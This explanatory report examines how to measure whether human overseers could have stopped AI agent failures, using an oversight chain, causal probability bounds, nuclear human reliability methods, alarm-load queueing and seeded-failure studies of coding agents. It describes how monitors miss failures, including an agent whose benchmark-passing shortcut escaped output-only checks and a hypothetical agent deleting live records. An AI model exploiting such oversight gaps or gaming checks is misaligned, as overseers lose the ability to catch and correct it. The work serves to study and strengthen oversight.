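# Measuring whether human overseers could have prevented AI agent failures

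## What it means to say that an overseer could have prevented a failure

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by acting in other software, for example by running code, editing files, moving money or changing records. Organisations that deploy agents usually assign a person, called an overseer, to watch the work and give them at least nominal power to stop or correct it. When an agent causes harm anyway, investigators have to work out whether the overseer could have caught and stopped the failure with the information, time and authority they had. Engineers and psychologists have studied versions of this problem for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where people supervise automatic machinery, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

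Preventability is the probability that a specified overseer, under specified conditions, would have stopped a given failure. An engineer at a desk with the right screen open may be almost certain to stop an accident that the same engineer would have almost no chance of stopping at home with a phone. Saying that someone could have stopped a failure is therefore not very informative without specifying who and under what conditions.

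### The oversight chain

In a hypothetical case, a company sets an agent to delete expired entries from its customer database overnight. The agent misjudges which entries have expired and starts deleting live records. A monitoring rule detects the burst of deletions and alerts an on-call engineer. Thirty minutes later, the nightly backup job copies the damaged database over the last good copy, and after that nobody can restore what the agent deleted.

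Those thirty minutes are the time available, which runs from the first signal an overseer could have seen to the moment when prevention becomes impossible. The time required is however long the engineer takes to notice, understand, decide and carry out a stop. For the records to survive, six things have to happen, and each can go wrong in its own way:

1. A signal reaches the engineer. If the monitoring rule counted only failed commands, it would stay silent, because every one of these deletions succeeds.
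2. The engineer notices it. The phone may be on silent, or the alert may be the fortieth of the night.
3. The engineer understands it. During a planned clean-up, a message about heavy activity on the customer table looks like a clean-up that is going well.
4. The engineer decides to act. Halting a job that another team approved has a cost, and waiting for a colleague to confirm feels safer.
5. The engineer has the means to act. Perhaps only the platform team can cut off the agent's access.
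6. The stop takes effect in time. Deletions already in the queue may keep running. And if the engineer halts the agent but forgets the backup job, that job will still overwrite the good copy on schedule.

This is the oversight chain. If any step fails, the company is no better off than if nobody had been on call. An engineer who understands everything but lacks the permission to act saves no records, and neither does one who has every permission but is asleep. Strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another, so a louder alarm does not help someone who cannot revoke the agent's access. A company that reports having had "a human in the loop" has therefore described its staffing without showing how likely that person was to prevent the failure. The case's thirty minutes make it possible to calculate that chance.

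With real agents, the middle of the chain is often the weak part. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, and on other people's studies. In one of its examples, Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to name the two US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and a user who wanted to check their steps would have had to read a 7,230-word log. The user received all the information, but hardly anyone would get through a log that long while the agents were still running.

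In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the group instead of averaging each fly separately. By luck, that fly was close to the average, so the result fell within tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. An overseer who checked only outputs would have seen no sign of it. These examples come from benchmark tasks and one laboratory, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does.

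### Conditions that the overseer and the system must meet

The chain lists events, while philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have approached the same problem by asking what must be true of the overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposed four conditions, which specialists took up in summer 2025 at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), says that effectiveness depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

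Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, including which action would reduce the risk. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference, and Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack it, as may a healthy person whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must also oversee the fairness of a recruitment system may lack this intention if fairness means inviting candidates who look weaker on paper.

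*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, turns these conditions into something closer to a checklist. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, the paper separates the overseer's capability from the intervention's feasibility. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with others who share the duty. Feasibility covers whether the action exists in the current situation, whether it addresses the risk, and how much effort, money and disruption it would involve.

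The database case shows why the separation is useful. Suppose the engineer has the permissions, the training and the will to act, but the only available stop takes forty minutes to work through the company's servers. The engineer is capable but the intervention is infeasible, so more training would not help. Now suppose that a one-click stop exists but the engineer has no login for it. An administrator could fix this in five minutes. If a review records both cases as "operator failed to intervene", the company can't tell from the record what to fix.

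The two schemes line up with the chain roughly as follows.

| Step in the chain | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Precondition in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signal reaches the overseer | Epistemic access | Information availability |
| Overseer notices | Epistemic access, self-control | Detection |
| Overseer understands | Epistemic access | Interpretation |
| Overseer decides to act | Fitting intentions, self-control | Capability (willingness) |
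| Overseer has the means | Causal power | Capability (authority, skill) and feasibility |
| Stop takes effect in time | Causal power | Feasibility |

Neither scheme lists time separately. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure can undermine the conditions and, in extreme cases, remove the overseer's causal power altogether, as when an override is available for only a split second. Gaube and colleagues mention the delay between a cue and the failure it points to. This seems to give time too little weight for agents that can do damage within minutes, which is one reason to keep the chain and its timing alongside the conditions. Both works are also conceptual. They describe what an assessor should look for but leave the measurement to others.

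### Whose ability is in question

"Could the engineer have stopped it?" can mean several things, and reviews often slide between them.

Saying that an overseer could have prevented a failure can mean that an ideal overseer would have prevented it. This person notices everything on the screen, draws every correct inference and acts at once, and is limited only by the signals, the permissions and the mechanics of stopping the agent. If even this person would have failed, better discipline could not have prevented the failure, and reviewers should turn to whoever designed the oversight arrangement. If the ideal overseer would have succeeded, reviewers can conclude little, because the same is true of nearly every accident that left an early trace in a log.

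It can also mean that a competent person in that post, with ordinary training, an ordinary workload and the same forty alerts, could have stopped the failure. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025), a guide for managers after a patient safety incident, includes a version of this standard called the "substitution test". Managers consider whether colleagues in the same role, with similar experience and qualifications, would have done the same thing in that situation. If so, the review goes back to the wider system.

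It can also mean that the person on duty would have stopped the failure. That depends on how well the engineer had slept, what they believed about the clean-up job, and whether the last colleague who halted a job got into trouble for it. A company that wants to forecast how well its current oversight will work needs the probability that the person on duty would step in, averaged over the people who take the shifts.

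Suppose the alert in the database case linked to a log of the deletions. The ideal person would open the log, see current customers in it and halt both jobs within two minutes. A competent engineer who had received a harmless alert with the same wording every week for a year may well finish another task before looking. The engineer on duty was at the end of a double shift and slept through the alert. All three descriptions are consistent with the same facts. Reviewers who conclude that "the engineer could have prevented the loss" have usually worked out what the ideal person could have done and applied that answer to the engineer on duty. Hindsight bias makes this mistake easy, because reviewers already know the outcome.

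### Learning, blame and the moral crumple zone

The purpose of the inquiry also matters. People who want to learn from a failure look for every step in the chain that somebody could strengthen, including steps far removed from the overseer's work, such as how long the company keeps its backups. Those who want to assign blame ask whether one person fell short of a standard that they could have met. NHS England separates the two purposes by letting managers use the tool only if an inquiry aimed at learning begins to raise concerns about an individual's actions.

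Being able to prevent a failure is still philosophically connected to being morally responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. It follows that an overseer who lacked the information or a working control is not morally responsible for the missed stop. They warn against reading this as a legal rule. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

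Public blame does not reliably follow that logic. It often falls on a human operator who had limited control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout, and shut off pumps meant to cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, the pilots raised the nose so steeply that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning came back.

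Elish does not deny that the operators' actions made things worse, but argues that they are blamed for structural reasons. Under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident then arises from the interaction between pilot and autopilot, the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned. A company could set up an agent in the same way, with an alert and a stop button that both pass inspection. Passi and Singh apply the term to the users of AI agents, who may end up "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

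Human operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered, and blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. An estimate of preventability can offer some of the same protection against misplaced blame. If a competent person in the same post would almost never have stopped the failure, it is a mistake to blame the one who happened to be there.

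### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Several steps of the chain require telling harmful actions from harmless ones, so Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Two rates measure how well a person or an automated monitor does this. The hit rate is the fraction of harmful actions flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless actions flagged.

Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect hit rate and one that flags nothing has no false alarms. Lowering the threshold for flagging an action generally raises both rates. Since most of what an agent does is harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the overseer with false alerts. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag 9 harmful actions and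 about 200 harmless ones, so about one alert in 23 would be real. An engineer might reasonably learn to ignore such alerts, and then miss a real one.

A hit also completes only some of the steps needed to prevent a failure. The hit rate counts a correct flag the same whether it comes in the first minute of thirty or the twenty-ninth.

### What European law requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The abilities it requires of overseers cover most of the oversight chain. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of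 the temptation to over-rely on it, override it, and halt it in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law published in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that tidies a company's customer database would probably not count as high-risk.

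Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and proportionate to the risk, but it sets no minimum hit rate, maximum response time or share of failures that an overseer must be able to stop. Sterz and colleagues judged its list of measures too vague to settle whether oversight is effective in a particular case, and expected that the courts would have to work out a definition. Technical standards might fill some of the gap, but they are late, and their delay was one of the reasons for the postponement. Clearer drafting alone would not solve the problem. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and the lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded, in the report by Langer and colleagues, that any threshold of sufficient oversight needs a normative judgement. A regulator could learn from measurement that an overseer would stop seven failures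 in ten, but would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the Act's record-keeping rules and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. For example, the database company's log might record to the second when the alert went out and when the backup ran. But if it leaves out what the alert looked like on the engineer's phone, nobody can tell from the log whether the engineer could have known that the records were live.

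## Calculating the chance that a person would have stopped the harm in time

Preventability concerns an event that did not happen. On the night when the agent deleted the customer records, the engineer either stepped in or did not, and no log can show how the same night would have gone otherwise. Epidemiologists and courts face the same difficulty when they ask whether a drug killed a patient who took it and died. For such cases the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity: the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as

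$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\ Y = \text{true})$$

where X is the cause, Y is the outcome, and $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome as it would have been without the cause. For oversight, X can mean that the agent ran unwatched and Y that harm followed. PN is then the share of the harms in unwatched runs that a watcher would have prevented. If somebody was on duty and missed the failure, reviewers have to compare that person with a stated substitute, a choice that accident investigators have to make as well.

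### What an experiment can establish

Suppose a company runs the same kind of task many times and tosses a coin before each run to decide whether an overseer watches. Harm occurs in 90% of the unwatched runs and 40% of the watched ones. Watching therefore reduces the number of harms per 100 runs from 90 to 40, a drop of 50. This means an overseer would have prevented at least 56% of the harms in the unwatched runs (50 out of 90), and possibly as many as 67%.

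The uncertainty arises because the company sees each run end only once, with a watcher or without. Two quite different mixtures of runs would give it the same results:

| How 100 runs would end | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with or without a watcher | 40 | 30 |
| Harm only without a watcher | 50 | 60 |
| Harm only with a watcher | 0 | 10 |
| No harm either way | 10 | 0 |

Both mixtures lead to harm in 90 of 100 unwatched runs and 40 of 100 watched ones. In mixture A, a watcher would have prevented 50 of the 90 harms, and in mixture B, 60 of the 90. The company could not tell the mixtures apart even by running the experiment a million times. It could restart the agent from a saved state with the same random numbers, but it could not reset the engineer, who would remember the first run.

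Tian and Pearl proved that, when chance alone decides which runs have a watcher,

$$\frac{\max[0,\ P(y \mid x)-P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \le PN \le \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\ P(y' \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the harm rate in unwatched runs (0.9), $P(y \mid x')$ is the harm rate in watched runs (0.4), and $P(y' \mid x')$ is the share of watched runs that end safely (0.6). The limits are 0.5/0.9 and 0.6/0.9. They also proved that nobody can tighten these limits without further assumptions or data.

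One such assumption is that oversight never causes harm. This rules out the third row of the table and makes the answer exactly 56%. Whether the assumption is true depends on the job. An engineer who halts a correct clean-up halfway through may leave the database worse off than if the agent had finished, so an assessor who reports the exact figure has to explain why that could not happen. For some purposes, the range is enough. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk, because the lower limit then exceeds one half. In the example, the risk is 2.25 times as high without a watcher, so most of the harms were preventable even at the lower limit.

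Facts about individual runs can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half of the company's runs are small jobs, which end in harm 80% of the time when unwatched and never when watched. The other half are large jobs, which always end in harm when unwatched and do so 80% of the time when watched. The overall rates are still 90% and 40%. But watching cannot have caused harm in the small jobs, since no watched small job ended in harm, or in the large ones, since they would all have ended in harm anyway. The chance that a watcher would have prevented a given harm in an unwatched run is therefore 56% overall. However, a watcher would have prevented every harm in the small jobs and a fifth of the harms in the large ones, so 56% is wrong for any particular incident. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*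 (2026) extends the idea to cases where analysts know only part of how the causes connect.

In practice, engineers watch the runs that worry them rather than a random sample, so watched runs may show more harm than unwatched ones even if watching helps. Tian and Pearl illustrate the problem with an invented lawsuit over a death. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who received a drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 who did not. The trial alone implies that the drug caused at least 12.5% of the deaths among those who took it. In ordinary medical records, which cover equal numbers of takers and non-takers, 2 of every 1,000 takers died, against 28 of every 1,000 non-takers. Combined with the trial, these records imply that the drug caused all of the takers' deaths, even though it looks protective in the records alone.

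The trial shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. In the records, patients who didn't take the drug and died also make up 1.4% of all patients. So none of the patients who took the drug would have died without it, and every taker who died would otherwise have lived. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to illustrate this, and real data will rarely give such a definite answer. Still, a company can learn more about its actual failures by combining a small randomised trial of oversight with records of which runs its engineers chose to watch than by using either source alone.

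All these calculations treat oversight as either present or absent. Tian and Pearl note that the probability of necessity is too crude when a cause works through several stages, and that the analysis then has to include those stages. A person who stops an agent goes through the six stages of the oversight chain, so the rest of the calculation has to follow those stages.

### Time required against time available

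Engineers in the nuclear industry have made calculations of this kind since the 1960s, under the name human reliability analysis. They estimate how likely a control-room crew is to fail at an action that the plant's safety depends on. In 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, published a method called IDHEAS-ECA, short for Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment. Analysts who use it go through five functions: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. For each one they estimate the probability of failure on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. They combine these into $P_c$, the probability that the crew gets something wrong although it has enough time. Separately, they estimate $P_t$, the probability that a crew working correctly at a normal pace runs out of time:

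$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1-(1-P_c)(1-P_t), \qquad P_t = P(T_{\text{required}} > T_{\text{available}})$$

Both times can vary, so the analyst takes each possible deadline, finds the chance that the crew would still be busy at that point, and weights that chance by how likely the deadline is.

The NRC counts the time required until the plant reaches the desired condition. If operators have to cool the reactor below a certain temperature, the time required includes the cooling, which can take much longer than opening the valves. In the database case, it would include the time until the queued deletions have stopped and somebody has cancelled the backup.

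Many analyses simply compare a single estimate of the time available with a single estimate of the time required. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that this can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. For example, a typical crew may finish comfortably while a slow one does not finish. For the time required, the NRC recommends a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Most crews cluster around the median and a few take far longer.

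The evidence behind the curves was weak at first but has improved. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) had curves showing how the chance of a correct diagnosis rises with time. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (2014), these came entirely from expert consensus, without data. In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, tested a rival model, Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR), by timing crews in simulators at eight plants through 30 scenarios. Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988), in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, found the model's basic hypotheses "partially valid". Another test, *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990), agreed with the framework but found that the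 results depended heavily on which type of behaviour the analyst chose for the task. These methods are still in use. Kancev and Hausherr (2025) compared THERP with a descendant of the EPRI model for a new risk model of the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland.

The EPRI experiments also supply real response times. INL reports that the median crew took 16 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand. After a coolant leak, it took about 23 minutes from the shutdown to start cooling and depressurising the reactor, and about 48 minutes to switch the emergency cooling over to recirculated water. The usual measure of spread is the log standard deviation, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. Its average ranged from 0.38 to 0.77, depending on the type of action. At 0.38, the slowest 5% of crews take at least 1.9 times as long as the median crew, and at 0.77, at least 3.5 times. Chang (2024),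 in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, adds that this ratio can reach six and is generally larger for short actions than for long ones.

### The database case in numbers

In the database case, the engineer has 30 minutes to stop the harm. Suppose that the response time is log-normal with a median of 15 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.8, which is slightly above the averages for trained crews in a simulator. The deadline is twice the median, so it is ln(2)/0.8 = 0.87 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, and the engineer has a 0.81 probability of stopping the harm in time. The engineer would therefore be too late in almost one case in five, a risk that a reviewer would miss by comparing only the median with the deadline.

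Suppose further that the alert reaches the engineer with probability 0.9, that the engineer correctly recognises the problem with probability 0.7, and that the engineer has the authority to act with probability 0.9. Then

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 0.46$$

No single step looks terrible, but the company would lose the data more than half the time. The calculation is useful for deciding what to improve.

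| Change | Probability of a timely stop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Median response time halved to 7.5 minutes | 0.54 |
| Log standard deviation halved to 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Recognition raised to 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Recognition raised to 0.95 and median halved | 0.74 |

Better recognition helps more than a faster response because most engineers who act already do so in time. Even an instant response would raise the chance of stopping the harm only to 0.57. Making response times more consistent helps exactly as much as halving the typical time. A company could make them more consistent by fixing whatever causes the slowest responses, such as a login that sometimes expires.

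The calculation treats the deadline as fixed, which is reasonable for a backup that runs on schedule but not for every failure. If the time available were also log-normal, with a median of 30 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of stopping the harm in time would fall from 0.81 to 0.77. The NRC warns that using a single value for the time available makes a missed deadline look less likely than it is. Chang still recommends fixed values for now, because analysts have little information about how the time available varies.

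Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.7 has to be the probability that an engineer recognises the problem once the alert has reached them. The 0.9 for authority has to apply to engineers who have recognised the problem, and the 0.81 to engineers who have recognised it and have the authority to act. Suppose the company takes its 0.9 from the roster, where one shift in ten goes to a trainee without access, and suppose trainees never recognise this kind of failure. Then everyone who recognises the failure has the authority to stop it, so the factor for authority should be 1 and the result is 0.51.

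The NRC's definition of response time covers only crews that never misunderstand the situation, but Chang points out that the simulator data include crews that started on the wrong procedure and later switched to the right one. An analyst who uses those times and also multiplies by a recognition rate counts some of the same mistakes twice.

After an incident, reviewers know how some of the steps went. If they can confirm from the records that the alert arrived, they set its factor to 1, and the probability rises from 0.46 to 0.51. If they can also confirm that the engineer had access, it rises to 0.56. A forecast made before the incident and an assessment made after it can therefore differ without either being wrong.

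### Alarm load

The recognition rate and the response time both depend on how many alerts the engineer receives, but the product holds them fixed. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, the monitor will raise an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, or about 111 false alarms for every true one.

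An engineer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Reading them all takes time away from other work, and a real alert has to wait behind the false ones. Suppose the agents perform 10,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, alerts arrive at random, and the engineer takes an average of three minutes to check each one. The standard formula for a single queue then gives an average wait of about five minutes before the engineer starts on a new alert. If the agents perform 50% more actions, the engineer is busy 95% of the time and the average wait rises towards 52 minutes. The deadline in the database case would pass before the engineer opened the message. A test of the engineer or the monitor alone would give the same result as before, because neither has changed.

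The effect on recognition is harder to calculate. The NRC lists distraction and mental fatigue among the factors that make errors more likely, and says that tired people become less vigilant and take shortcuts in diagnosis. But people can also miss an alarm when nothing else competes for their attention. In a training scenario that Chang describes, a cooling pump failed when no other alarms were lit, and one crew in fourteen missed it. Most failures to detect a signal in the simulator data happened when crews had no written instructions to look for it. Overseers of AI agents will often lack such instructions too.

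If the large number of alerts lowered recognition from 0.7 to 0.5 and raised the median response time from 15 to 20 minutes, the probability of a timely stop would fall from 0.46 to 0.28. Those two changes are guesses, and experiments are needed to measure the real ones. But they show why improving the monitor alone can be a mistake. Suppose the company lowers the alarm threshold so that the monitor flags 99% of harmful actions instead of 90%, and false alarms rise from 1% to 5% of harmless actions. There are now about 505 false alarms for each true one. If recognition falls from 0.7 to anything below 0.64, a timely stop is less likely than before, even if response times stay the same.

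One way to reduce reviewers' workload is to send them only the cases in which the agent is likely to be wrong. How much this helps varies, even between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the work in one system and 29.6% in the other. Many companies still limit how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes instead. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This avoids overwhelming people with alarms but requires their attention every few steps, and Gaube and colleagues list the frequency of interventions among the factors that determine whether intervening is feasible.

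### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic is easy, but each input needs a source. A company can test whether the alert fires by running its monitor on known failures, and it can look up who has access. To measure how often people recognize a failure and how quickly they respond, it has to observe them at work, usually in drills or experiments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, rather than only check that an approval step exists. It also explains why a single recognition rate can't cover all failures, since a person who approves a general plan has no chance of catching a wrong detail in a later command.

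Even after decades of simulator studies, the nuclear industry has little data on response times outside main control rooms, according to Chang. The NRC has also warned in a report on simulator research that findings from one study often do not apply to others, because plants and study designs differ. The NRC still uses the method outside control rooms. One of its worked examples compares an estimated distribution of the time required with the 60 seconds available in a confined space.

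Where data are missing, analysts ask people who know the work. They may ask what share of crews would finish within 30 minutes and within 40, then fit a curve to the answers. In a hypothetical example from the NRC, the answers are 50% and 95%, which imply a log standard deviation of about 0.17. That is less than half the smallest average in the EPRI experiments. People can easily guess too narrow a range, and using a spread of 0.17 in the database case would raise the 0.81 probability to nearly 1.

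The guidance on estimating these times also relies partly on expert opinion. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on how to estimate the time required and the time available. Four NRC specialists in human reliability and two industry risk experts took part, and two more industry experts answered by email. The participants discussed approaches and pitfalls but did not supply numbers.

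A small amount of data can still correct a guess. INL describes how analysts start from a method's own estimate and update it with simulator results using Bayes' rule. The database company could do the same with seeded failures, which are errors that testers deliberately put into an agent's work. Suppose it gives its initial estimate of 0.7 for the probability of recognition the same weight as ten observations, and its engineers then recognise 10 of 20 seeded failures. The estimate drops to (7 + 10)/(10 + 20), or 0.57, and the probability of a timely stop drops to 0.37.

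Until a company has such data, it should report a range. If the alert and authority factors could each be between 0.8 and 0.95, recognition between 0.5 and 0.85, and the chance of being in time between 0.74 and 0.96, the product could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.74. Reporting only 0.46 would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

### When the steps depend on each other

Conditional factors account for the order of the steps, but averages over different kinds of night can still mislead. Suppose half of all nights are quiet, with a recognition rate of 0.9 and a 0.96 chance of being in time, and half are busy, with figures of 0.5 and 0.66. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.81. If the alert and authority factors are each 0.9, the engineer stops the failure with probability 0.70 on a quiet night and 0.27 on a busy one. The average is 0.48, close to the 0.46 from the simple product, so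 multiplying the averages is accurate enough for a yearly forecast but badly wrong for a particular incident.

Applying a company's yearly average to each incident also exaggerates how preventable the failures in its incident file were. Overseers catch most failures on quiet nights, so about 71% of the failures that get through happen on busy nights. Across all the failures that get through, the average chance that a similar engineer would have stopped them under the same conditions is 0.39. A company that used the yearly average instead would judge the people on duty too harshly.

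Dependence matters most when a company adds a second overseer. If two engineers each have a 0.46 chance of stopping the failure and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one stops it is 0.71. But both rely on the same monitoring rule and read the same misleading message. If the alert reaches both or neither, and both understand it or neither does, the second engineer helps only when the first lacks access or is too slow. The probability that at least one stops the failure is then 0.58, so the second engineer adds about half as much as if their chances were independent.

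When nuclear analysts consider whether a crew could recover from its own error, the NRC cautions them that "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors". Under NRC guidance on dependency, analysts work out how the failure of one action changes the context of the next. According to Chang's summary, they check whether the two actions involve the same equipment, people, location or procedure, and whether they fall close together in time. Two engineers on the same rota who use the same dashboard would meet most of these criteria.

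### Critics of human reliability analysis and their opponents

Some critics object to the whole approach. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) argue in *Human Reliability Analysis* that the early methods treated people like valves or microchips, each with its own failure rate, and that later methods only partly corrected this. People adapt to the system around them. They may take less care once a machine has more safeguards, and each member of a team may assume that a colleague has done the checking. What counts as an error can also depend on who is judging, and a sensible decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Managers who trust the model too much overlook the failures it leaves out.

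INL says that nobody has satisfactorily demonstrated the accuracy of the predicted error rates, and that the methods handle dependence between actions poorly. The methods also tend to treat influences on performance as separate when they interact. For example, time pressure causes stress, but many methods add their effects. The newer NRC method still adds most of its weights, so if two conditions each triple the error rate on their own, together they multiply it by five, not nine. Which figure is more accurate is an empirical question.

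Defenders can reply that researchers have tested the methods. In the NRC's International HRA Empirical Study, analysts predicted how crews would perform in simulated accidents at the Halden reactor project in Norway, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did. Fourteen crews each went through four scenarios. A US study followed, and *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* documents both. These tests are a serious answer to the charge that nobody can check the numbers, but they have not settled the argument. INL used the Halden data and still considered accuracy unproven. Chang says the NRC's newer work aimed partly to reduce disagreement between analysts and between methods.

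INL also makes a narrower defence of the methods, which is that they have proved robust for estimating the risk of damage to a reactor core, where crews follow detailed written procedures in a control room. It does not consider them validated for less scripted work. Overseeing an AI agent is usually closer to this less scripted work, since the failure may be new and the engineer may have no procedure for it. Analysts can reuse the structure of the calculation for agents, but not the nuclear error rates.

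Adhikari and colleagues think these methods do the most good when used to find and roughly rank weaknesses while there is still time to change the design, rather than to produce a final probability, for example for a licence. The database case partly supports this. With a median response time of 15 minutes, raising recognition to 0.95 helps more than halving the response time, whatever the spread. But if the median is really more than about 21 minutes, halving the response time helps more. The company can choose between the two without knowing whether its overall figure is 0.46 or 0.40, but it does need to measure how quickly its engineers respond.

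## Experiments in which people watch an agent that fails

The 70% recognition rate in the database case was a guess. Experimenters can measure such a rate with seeded failures. They give someone an agent's faulty work to check and count how often the error remains afterward.

Seeding also removes doubt about what would have happened without a watcher, because the error always goes through if nobody intervenes. The harm rate in unwatched runs is therefore 100%, and Tian and Pearl's upper and lower limits are equal. If people remove the error in 40% of watched runs, its preventability is 40%, apart from sampling error, for those people under those conditions. In the experiments below, people stopped from 8% to over 80% of failures, depending on the error and on what they had to do about it.

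### Where checking breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python to write six small functions with the help of a coding agent. The functions handled tasks such as billing, waiting lists and attendance for a business that runs classes. For two functions, the agent's code was correct. For another two, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. The last two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the check. The code had to pass the check before participants could submit it, and the researchers told them the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

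In the billing task, the agent had to work out what each member owed. Its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this mistake, because the total should be zero. Careful readers could also find it in the code. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it.

One participant did nothing on a final task, which left 71 cases with a silent defect. The researchers traced how far each one got.

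| Stage | Cases reaching it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required check | 65 of 71 | 92% |
| Checking relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Defect recognised | 30 | 86% |
| Defect fixed | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 of 71, or 39%.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that revealed the defect. In six of these, the participant ran only the required check. In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five, the participant tested for a plausible problem that the code did not have. In the other nine failures, the participant either misread output that exposed the defect (five) or recognised the defect but failed to fix it (four).

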